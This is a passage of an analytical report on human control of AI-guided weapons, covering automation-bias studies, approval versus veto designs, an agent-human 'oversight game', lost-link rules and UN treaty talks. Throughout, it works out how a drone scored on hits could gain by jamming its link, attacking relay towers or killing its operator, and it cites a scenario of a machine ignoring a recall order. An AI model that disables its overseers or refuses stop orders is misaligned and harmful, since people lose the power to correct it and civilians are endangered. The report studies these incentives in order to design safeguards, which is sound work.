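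*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, shows that the veto version performed best on several measures, but its drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Someone comparing the versions only on speed and efficiency could therefore have chosen the one most dangerous to its own side.

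The 12 people completed only 24 half-hour sessions in total, an average of six for each version, so a few errors could have changed the ranking. The experiment also had no version at level 5, because the operators in the other three versions had to start each shot themselves instead of agreeing to the machine's proposal. Cummings and Mitchell describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with exception directly, using up to four drones per operator. Consent produced the best performance and the best awareness of the situation in one study, but made no difference in the other.

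### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. An operator who approves a bad strike makes an error of commission, and one who fails to veto it may make an error of omission.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they played ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser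 as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. People with a moderate background seemed the most willing to defer, with an estimated rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

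About half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on a statistical model, was about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

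The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The model adjusted for this, but could not adjust for every other difference between West Point cadets in 2025 and the public in 2022.

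Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust, but this figure is probably too high. It seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The paper counts 1,592 rounds, close to the total of about 1,560 expected for all easier rounds with AI advice, given 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

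The 8% may be too optimistic for an operator who approves strikes. The cadets made their own judgement before they saw the advice, but an operator sees the drone's proposal first. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter most under a veto, and its adviser was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator has more reason to stop checking a drone that is right 19 times in 20.

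### Patriot, Lavender and Maven

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the American Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The system was supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The error was more dangerous because the established practice was to default to the automated settings. On this account, the operators were only part of the problem, because their organisation had taught them to leave much of the work to the machine.

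People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

The evidence from Gaza is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system that searches databases of suspected combatants. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief lists Gaza among the places where observers have already seen people rubber-stamp AI recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong, and focus instead on the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the important human decision was made before any operator looked at a picture.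 A commander who accepts targets at 90% confidence has agreed that about one in ten may be wrong, assuming the confidence scores are accurate.

Armed forces are also asking fewer people to handle more targets. The American Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, let a team of 20 match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

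Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets and choose the weapons, but The Cipher Brief asks when that validation becomes a fiction. At the maximum rate, a new target arrives every 50 seconds, day and night. One analyst could not review them properly, but 20 analysts on duty at all times would have almost 17 minutes for each target. Whether approval is a formality therefore depends on how many people share the work as well as on the number of targets, and these systems are attractive partly because they need fewer people.

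### A thousand proposed strikes

Suppose drones propose 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong. The operator catches 40% of the wrong ones and approves everything else. This stops 20 wrong strikes, but the other 30 go ahead with a human's approval.

The operator has reduced the share of wrong strikes among those carried out from 5% to 3%, but their 98% approval rate could easily be mistaken for rubber-stamping. A perfect operator would approve 95%, and so would one who refused 50 strikes at random and caught only two or three of the wrong ones. Commanders therefore can't judge an operator by the approval rate. They could learn more by occasionally inserting proposals they know to be wrong, with the weapon locked, and counting how many the operator refuses.

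Now suppose the operator has time to examine only half of the proposals, and that this half contains 25 of the wrong ones. None of the unexamined strikes happen under consent, but all of them happen under exception.

| How the operator works | Wrong strikes | Sound strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, examines all 1,000 and catches 40% | 30 | 950 |
| Exception, examines half and catches 40% of the errors there | 40 | 950 |
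| Consent, examines half and catches 40% of the errors there | 15 | 475 |
| Consent, hurries through all 1,000 and catches 20% | 40 | 950 |

Requiring approval prevents many more wrong strikes than a veto does, as long as the operator leaves unexamined proposals unanswered. It also blocks 475 sound strikes, so the commander will want the operator to work faster. If the operator hurries and catches half as many errors, requiring approval protects people on the ground only as much as a veto would.

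### Deciding each strike or designing the system

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, soldiers or a drone see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. They have to judge the van by cues such as how it moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, designers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the person is relying on intuition under stress.

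Santoro argues that if a model trained on extensive data can't handle a combat situation, a single operator under extreme time pressure probably can't either. This is his reply to the usual objection that combat is too unpredictable for any model. He thinks the decision that matters is how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, and that armed forces should make it in advance through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then monitor the system for signs of problems across many strikes instead of second-guessing individual ones.

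In the invented example, designers who reduced the wrong proposals from 50 to 30 would prevent 20 wrong strikes, as many as the operator does. If the operator still caught 40% of the remaining 30, only 18 would go through. But if the operator relaxed as the system improved and caught only 10%, 27 would go through, and the human check would prevent only 3 wrong strikes.

Monitoring for systemic failure is a weak substitute for individual approval in the short run. If a fault raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, the first 40 strikes would include about four wrong ones instead of two, a difference that could well be chance. Monitoring also requires knowing which strikes were wrong, which may take days to establish or never become clear. It can stop a faulty system from continuing, but only after the system has made some of the mistakes that individual approval is meant to prevent.

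Santoro's argument applies to an operator who has no more information than the system. It is weaker when the operator knows something the drone can't see, such as the position of a friendly patrol. Armed forces that want approval to be a real decision therefore have to give the operator another source of information as well as more time.

Another argument for individual approval is that it makes it clearer who is responsible. A commander who decides to bomb a building that turns out to be a school can face consequences. If a machine decides, it is harder to say whether to blame the engineer, the official who bought the system or the leader who authorised its use. Santoro answers that everyone in the chain bears some responsibility, and that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Armed forces could extend those distinctions to the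 people who design, test and buy AI systems.

That may be a good way to assign blame afterwards, but the laws of war require judgements about particular attacks, and an engineer who set an acceptable level of risk two years ago never considered this one. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who fear that operators will become passive recipients of a machine's output, which could undermine compliance with those laws. This is a reason both to keep individual decisions and not to count a hurried click as one. It would be fair to hold an operator responsible for the 30 wrong strikes if they had ten minutes and independent information for each, but not if they had ten seconds and only the drone's picture.

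The Cipher Brief proposes that armed forces state, for each type of mission, what role the human has in the decision and what they give up by choosing that role. It would keep individual authorisation for slow, high-stakes decisions and allow more autonomy in urgent defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, for example, destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for approval of each shot, because delay during a mass attack could lead to deaths. This division is sensible, but Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft, is also an air-defence system. It is safer to let a defensive weapon fire without individual approval when no friendly aircraft could be in its area.

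### An agent that chooses when to ask

An operator who cannot examine everything could concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, the agent's existing policy proposes an action. The agent then chooses whether to *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, and at the same moment the human chooses whether to *trust* the agent or *oversee* it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

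The human therefore cannot veto an agent that plays, and a question that nobody examines counts as permission. Overman and Bayati chose these rules to represent situations in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. They wanted to find out when an agent would have its own reasons to ask.

In the main version, the agent and the human share one score, which falls whenever the agent takes an unsafe action, asks a question or receives a check. Suppose a wrong strike costs 40 points, a question costs 1 and a check costs 1, and that a check always catches a wrong strike. At a site with a 30% chance of being wrong, the average losses are:

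| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | 12 | 13 |
| Agent asks | 13 | 2 |

Asking and overseeing together is best here. It is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong strike is above 5%, because the expected harm then exceeds the 2 points lost to the question and the check. At a site where that chance is 1%, acting alone loses only 0.4 points on average, so the pair does better to save the operator's attention.

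In the table, the two can also get stuck with the agent always playing and the human always trusting, because neither can improve the score by changing alone. The agent only loses a point by asking if the human never checks, and the human only loses a point by checking if the agent never asks.

Overman and Bayati prove two guarantees. One says that if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking at some step, the human does at least as well too. This requires two conditions:

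- The game must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that one shared quantity, the potential, tracks both players' incentives: when either player changes policy, that player's expected score changes by exactly as much as the potential.
- The game must satisfy the *ask-burden assumption*. The part of the human's score that lies outside the potential must not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Roughly, the human must not benefit from being asked for its own sake.

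A shared score satisfies both conditions automatically. Hamilton's drone could not satisfy both, because firing on a site beside a hospital without asking would earn it 10 points but leave its commanders worse off.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the human's and the agent's rewards differ. Suppose each can depart from a common reward by up to κ points at every step, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. When the agent gains by not asking, the human may then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) points. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 400 points.

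The other guarantee applies when the players share a score and at least one pair of policies is completely safe. One of the safe pairs then needs the least asking and checking, and neither player acting alone can reduce the amount further without giving up safety. The theorem guarantees that this pair exists, but not that learning will find it instead of the trap.

In the experiments, learning did find good solutions. One agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava on it. At first, the agent asked and its overseer checked about half the time. By the end, the rate had fallen to 28.2% and the agent took no steps into the lava. The overseer did not know the way to the goal and only replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones.

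Overman and Bayati then used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tools such as email, payments and smart locks. Two separately trained versions of a language model played the agent and the human. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human checked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

No real person took part in these scenarios, and a check always made the risky step safe. If the operator catches only 40% of wrong strikes, a check in the example is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 12.5%. The agent's best strategy would then be to strike a site with a 10% chance of being wrong without asking for a check. The agent also has to know which sites are doubtful. If it is confident but wrong, it will not ask, and the operator will never see the site.

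The ask-burden assumption also conflicts with the argument from responsibility, because if it matters in itself that a person decides each strike, the human benefits from being asked. Designers could include that benefit in the shared score by penalising every strike the agent makes without asking. With a large enough penalty, the agent would ask about all 1,000 strikes, and the operator would again have too many to examine.

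## Safeguards for weapons when the operator or the link is lost

An uncrewed vehicle is in a *lost link* state when it has lost communication with its operator, and designers have to decide beforehand what it will do then. A weapon that needs approval for each shot can't fire once the enemy jams its radio, so armies have a reason to let it fire without approval when the link is lost. But that permission can bring back the AI's incentive to disable its operator or the link, which the need for approval had removed.

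### Four responses to a lost link

A drone that loses its link can return to base, loiter until contact resumes, continue to a target that the operator has already approved, or select a new one. The ten-target example shows which of these options would reward the drone for breaking the link, perhaps by flying behind a hill or destroying the mast or aircraft that relays the operator's signals. In that example, the drone needs approval for each shot, earns 10 points per hit and scores 70 with the link intact.

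If the drone returns to base when the link breaks, it earns nothing more, so it loses 70 points by breaking the link at the start. If it loiters instead, it loses the same amount if contact never resumes, but only some time if contact resumes. Breaking the link later gains it nothing either, though after the seventh approved hit it has no further points to lose.

If a drone continues to an approved target after losing its link, the operator can no longer cancel the attack. Suppose the operator calls off one approved attack in ten, as in the earlier example. A drone that holds *m* approvals and expects *j* more then gains *m* − 9*j* points by breaking the link. It loses 53 points if it has one approval and expects six more, but gains 7 if it already has all seven. Approvals that lapse unless the operator renews them remove this gain, but then jamming the link also ends the attack.

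A target can also change after the operator approves it. In a working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a bus that carried troops but returned to civilian use before the strike. A tank or military radar is much less likely to become civilian before the weapon arrives, so a weapon that loses its link can more safely continue toward one.

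If the drone is allowed to select new targets once the link is down, it can hit all ten targets and score 100 points. Breaking the link then gains it 30 points, as in the veto-only design, even though the drone's makers could truthfully say that it requires approval whenever its radio works.

| Response to a lost link | Score with the link | Score after breaking it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 70 | 0 | −70 |
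| Loiter, contact never resumes | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Continue, one approval in hand and six to come | 63 | 10 | −53 |
| Continue, all seven approvals in hand | 63 | 70 | +7 |
| Select new targets | 70 | 100 | +30 |

Which attack earns the 30 points depends on how the weapon detects a lost link. If it checks only for a radio signal, the weapon stays locked after the operator dies because the transmitter keeps sending, so the drone gains by attacking the tower but not the operator. If it measures the time since the operator's last message, killing the operator also unlocks the weapon.

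A cap on strikes made without a link only partly removes the drone's incentive to break the link. With a cap of three, the drone loses 40 points if it breaks the link at the start, but after seven approved hits it gains 30 by breaking the link and attacking the three refused sites. To prevent this, the cap would have to count approved strikes too, and commanders can't know in advance how many they will approve. It is better to make permission to fire without a link depend on something the drone can't change, such as a decision the commander makes before launch.

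### The case for firing alone under jamming

Human approval requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. The Lieber Institute essay *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by the president of the American Society for AI, argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front line where movement is close to suicidal. Others estimate that it is 15 to 20 kilometres deep and widening. Jamming inside the belt routinely cuts the link, and the drone's automatic guidance then completes the attack. The human's part therefore often ends when the drone locks on to the target, hundreds of metres before impact.

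That is the third response in the table, and Ukrainian drones have apparently begun to use the fourth as well. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections") reported that Ukrainian manufacturers nevertheless expect a human to keep making the decision to strike, even as reconnaissance drones fly without an operator.

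The Lieber Institute essay accepts that human approval still works in places. The link to a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, and armies can deliberate before approving attacks where the enemy has little electronic warfare. The essay objects to making approval the main safeguard, because jamming prevents it in the conditions where an army most needs the weapon.

Scoring only hits exaggerates the benefit of firing without approval, because it counts the three refused sites as gains. Suppose instead that jamming ruins 60% of the missions that require approval, and that the commanders lose *c* points for each wrong strike. Requiring approval is then worth 70 × 0.4 = 28 points on average, while firing at every site without approval is worth 70 − 3*c*, which is better only if *c* is less than 14. If each wrong strike loses 40 points, firing without approval is worth −50, and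 an army would do better to require approval and accept the ruined missions.

If the drone can identify two of the three refused sites by itself, firing alone is worth 70 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a wrong strike. When *c* is 40, that is 30 points, slightly more than the 28 from waiting for approval. The cost also varies with the place. It may be close to zero over empty enemy ground and far above 40 beside a hospital, so a single rule for the whole battlefield will be too strict in one place or too loose in the other.

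### Two reported attacks

In June 2026 a report surfaced that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says the attack took place near Bakhmut two years earlier and killed at least two combatants, who were probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The account comes from a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

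Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says he also claimed that the drones had no communications link and relied on onboard AI. A manufacturer has an interest in such a story, and his word doesn't establish how the drones chose what to hit. The claim is plausible, since a company could build such a weapon, but it is weak evidence of a confirmed first.

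The physical evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip on board but apparently no antenna for communicating with an operator, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded it had guided itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

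A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could call the drone off. It is much weaker evidence of what the drone decided for itself, since a drone can steer by camera towards a place that a person chose. On this account, the drone hit a building on the way to something else and didn't select the three people. The conclusion about its guidance also comes from one side in the war, though from people who had the wreckage.

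Neither weapon, as described, would have gained anything by attacking its operator, because nobody could refuse a target after launch and the operator's death would not have changed what the weapon did in flight. Taking the human out of the loop removes the incentive in Hamilton's story, but it also removes the protection the operator was there to provide.

Other cases may be harder to judge. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cautions that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists told the Associated Press that armies had used drones able to strike independently in some instances, though not yet widely.

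### The case against autonomy that nobody can observe

After a drone flies into a jammed area, its own side may never learn what it saw or hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this makes human control an illusion, because people made their only choices before launch, when they picked a category of target, such as fuel tanks, without seeing the actual target. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose weapon killed somebody unforeseeably while out of contact.

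The laws of war bind the people who plan an attack, so a court could examine an army's decision to launch a weapon it can't predict. But without a record of the strikes, a commander can't find out which ones were wrong and correct the next mission, and trainers can't score the drone's decisions.

The ICRC objects most to autonomous weapons that target people. It has difficulty imagining a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A drone can recognise a missile launcher by its shape, but to recognise that a man is trying to surrender, it may have to detect a gesture that lasts a second.

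An enemy with a jammer can also choose where the drone loses its link. If losing the link switches the drone to autonomous fire, the enemy can trigger that above a decoy, or beside a school whose destruction would embarrass the side flying the drone. Homeland Security Newswire notes that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to distort what an AI system observes. An operator with other sources of information might notice the deception, but can't stop the drone from firing while the link is jammed.

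### Setting autonomy by place and time

The Lieber Institute essay proposes that commanders divide the operating area into cells on a map. Each cell would have a risk classification, a limit on how much a weapon may do on its own, and a time when that permission expires. Each weapon would have a certified rating for each kind of task. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone with the right rating could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with higher ratings could make targeting decisions, and others would need direct human control.

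The commander loads the map before launch. The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a line on the map or its clock reaches a set time, without needing a message. When a time window expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode until a commander issues a new designation. The essay compares this with *kill boxes* and no-fire areas, which armies use to permit or forbid attacks in particular places. It also cites Aegis warships, whose commanders choose in advance how the system will respond to different threats instead of approving each intercept.

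This proposal is meant to settle responsibility, but it also removes most of the incentive to break the link. The drone can't fire without an operator in a cell that requires human control, and it can already fire alone in an open cell. Jamming the radio changes neither rule. The incentive remains only where an operator watches an open cell and can still object. If a convoy of refugees enters that cell and the operator wants to stop three strikes, the drone again gains 30 points by losing contact.

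The map has to be accurate and stay accurate as people move. The author concedes that this is the main difficulty, and that a certified rating guarantees nothing. A drone's estimate of its own position also drifts when it can't use satellite navigation. Suppose the error grows by 50 metres a minute and the nearest hospital is 1 kilometre outside the cell. After 20 minutes the drone could be over the hospital while its instruments place it inside the cell, so its permission has to end well before then. Under the essay's proposal, a drone would not be certified for autonomous use in any cell whose tolerance is smaller than the drone's error.

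### Which safeguard blocks which attack

A map limits where a drone may act alone, but it doesn't stop the drone from forging an approval or ramming a tower. Designers need several safeguards because each one blocks a different way to cause harm.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated orders | Forging or replaying an approval | Deceiving the operator into a genuine one |
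| Interlock outside the learning system | Firing without an order | Using the aircraft itself as a weapon, unless the lock covers steering |
| Zones around operators and relays | Direct attack on the overseer or tower | Hiding from the signal behind a hill |
| Limits of time and area | Hunting indefinitely after contact ends | Any attack inside the limits |
| Separate abort channel | Continuing when the main link or first operator fails | Jamming that blocks both channels |
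| Two-person approval | Reliance on one mistaken or captured operator | A second person who copies the first |
| Tests for attacks on the weapon's own side | Fielding a policy that already makes such attacks | Attacks that the simulator can't represent |

Authentication works best if the drone can check an order but not create one. With a digital signature, the operator's equipment signs the order with a secret key, and the drone holds a different key that can only verify signatures. The signed message also has to name the target and carry a time or serial number, or the drone could use an approval for one site at another. Designers may accept weaker proof for a stop order, because a false stop wastes a mission while a false order to fire can kill people. But a stop order still needs some proof, because otherwise an enemy could send every drone home.

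The interlock should receive and check the order by itself, with its own clock and position sensor. If it relies on the learned policy to report that approval has come or that the link is down, the policy effectively controls the weapon's release. On a drone that carries its warhead into the target, the interlock also has to be able to override the steering, because even with the firing circuit locked, the impact alone could bring down an antenna or kill someone.

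Exclusion zones go out of date when the link fails. Suppose the operator works from a truck that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, and the drone has a 2-kilometre exclusion zone around the truck's last known position. After 20 minutes the truck could be 10 kilometres away, so the zone would have to grow to 12 kilometres to give the same protection. If the battlefield is a belt 25 kilometres deep, a zone that size would rule out much of it. An enemy who captures the drone can also use the stored zone to help find the operator.

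Limits on time and area reduce the incentive to break the link but do not remove it. A drone that has time to reach only one of the three refused sites before its window closes gains 10 points by breaking the link instead of 30. These limits also restrict the damage from ordinary errors, so they are useful even if no drone learns to attack its operator.

An abort channel needs its own frequency and preferably its own operator, because a backup that shares the main antenna fails when that antenna does. It also needs a rule for what the drone does when the channel goes silent. If the drone stops only when it receives an abort message, it can protect its attack by cutting the channel. If it must stop whenever a steady signal disappears, cutting the channel ends the attack, but enemy jamming does too.

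Two-person approval should require both people to approve a strike and let either one stop it. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed strikes, an operator who catches 40% of the errors lets 30 wrong strikes through. A second reviewer who independently catches 40% of those would reduce the number to 18, but if the second person trusts the first, it stays near 30. Requiring two approvals also makes it more likely that a lost message blocks a strike. If each approval fails to arrive 5% of the time, needing two instead of one lowers the drone's expected score from 66.5 to about 63.2. If one person's approval is enough when the other is lost, the drone can gain by killing whichever of them refuses more often.

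Testing requires a simulator in which the operator, the tower and the drone's own antenna can each fail, and in which any of these failures stops the operator's refusals. Testers should freeze the drone's policy first, or it may learn from the test to attack the operator or the link. If 300 missions produce no attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 missions without an attack. These figures apply only to situations like the simulated ones.

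Colijn and Podar (2025) warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a system may behave well under test and differently in the field, although they illustrate this with invented scenarios and ran no experiments. Test results can also become outdated if a weapon keeps learning after its makers have certified it. The results then describe a policy the weapon no longer has, so a drone that passed the tests could still discover the 30 points in combat.

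### A weapon that may refuse but never fire alone

Designers could give the drone a veto, so that it fires only if the operator orders the strike and the drone detects no reason against it. The drone may detect something that appeared after the operator approved the strike, such as a soldier raising his hands or a family walking into the yard.

Engineers already build fixed limits that hold "regardless of received instructions" into life-saving military drones, according to the Lieber Institute essay. In a weapon, such a limit would add to the operator's judgement without replacing it. Suppose the operator has approved 980 of the 1,000 strikes, and 30 of those approvals are wrong. If the machine blocks a third of the wrong strikes and mistakenly refuses 2% of the sound ones, 20 wrong strikes and 931 sound ones go ahead. The benefit shrinks if the machine's check uses the same camera that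 misled the operator.

The drone gains nothing by killing its operator under this arrangement, because it still can't fire without an order. But if it earns points only for hits, it has no incentive to refuse any order, and adding points for refusals gives it an incentive to detect civilians who aren't there. It is safer to leave the check to a separate program that was scored in training on whether its refusals were right.

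A machine's permission to refuse orders must not extend to orders to stop. In one of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, commanders try to recall a unit as a situation calms down, but the machine treats the recall as contrary to its goal to "defend at all costs" and continues. Its refusal prolongs the use of force. Firing should require the agreement of both the human and the machine, so that either can prevent a shot.

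The rule suits planned attacks better than air defence. If a machine wrongly fails to intercept an incoming missile, people on its own side may die. An enemy who learns what stops it from firing could also exploit this, for example by painting a red cross on the missile.

### American and British rules

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 was still in force in late September 2026. The Pentagon had missed the 90-day deadline to update it in President Trump's June order, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which describes a Washington Post investigation. Broadly, the 2023 text requires human judgement in controlling autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires their operators to follow the laws of war and applicable treaties.

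Its clause on time and area matters most once a link has failed. A weapon without a radio link can't get further input from its operator, so it has to stop outside the limits its commander intended. The clause lets it continue within those limits. These requirements, like the directive's measures against tampering and unintended engagements, govern what the finished weapon does. They don't cover what earned it points in training, so a drone trained on 10 points per hit could satisfy all of them on paper.

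Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June 2026 that British officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The armed forces minister has since insisted both that there "must be a human in the loop" and that it must be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required".

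An engineer could build this, although the Lieber Institute essay calls it a contradiction. The weapon would need approval until something switched it to autonomous fire, so its safety would depend on what triggers the switch. The drone has no way to trigger a switch that only a commander can set, and only before launch, but if a lost signal triggers it, the drone gains 30 points by losing the signal. The British argument, as reported, is about who should choose targets, and the minister's words specify neither the switch nor the training reward.

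### The United Nations talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows the state of the draft that December, before the final negotiations.

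The draft describes these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that selects new targets after losing its link would fit this description even if it requested approval while its radio worked, because the description depends on what the system can do. A weapon still counts if a person sets the type of target beforehand. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore count if it picked out the tanks itself, but perhaps not if it was only steering to a fixed point.

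Several of the draft's measures match the safeguards above. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" it can destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" matters under jamming because a drone without an antenna can't receive an order to deactivate, but it could meet the requirement by using a timer to destroy or neutralise itself.

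The draft never settled whether a person has to supervise each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recorded that the group's chair asked in a 2025 consultation whether the law always requires direct control or oversight when a weapon selects and engages a target. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegation later said that the references to human control did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

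The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's statement in another UN transcript. American and Russian diplomats had already weakened it in a closed session, where they spent about 15 hours on amendments. The Washington Post's sources said these removed a requirement for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) carried the same report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists further losses, including the references to predictability and reliability, which the ICRC had called essential in August. The final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but it gives weapon designers less guidance on what that means in practice.

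In November the convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Russia blocked this, as any single party can. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the prohibitions had been removed and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

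Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia, while diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that the American delegation wanted a statement everyone could accept and that Russia was stalling. RBC-Ukraine, citing the same source, reported that Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement.

The outcome creates no new limits on any weapon. The experts have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Existing humanitarian law still applies in the meantime, so an army must distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions even when its drones have no working radio.

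The December draft did not address how a weapon is rewarded in training. Its closest clause, on mission parameters, covers only changes the weapon makes to its own instructions, and a drone can attack its operator without making any such change, simply by pursuing its original score. Colijn and Podar had criticised a 2024 version for neglecting weapons that might resist shutdown, but the later draft still required only that deactivation be possible. The September amendments also removed the references to design and development, the stage at which engineers choose the score. States could restore those references by 2028 and require developers to show that a weapon's training score doesn't rise when its operator dies or its link fails.
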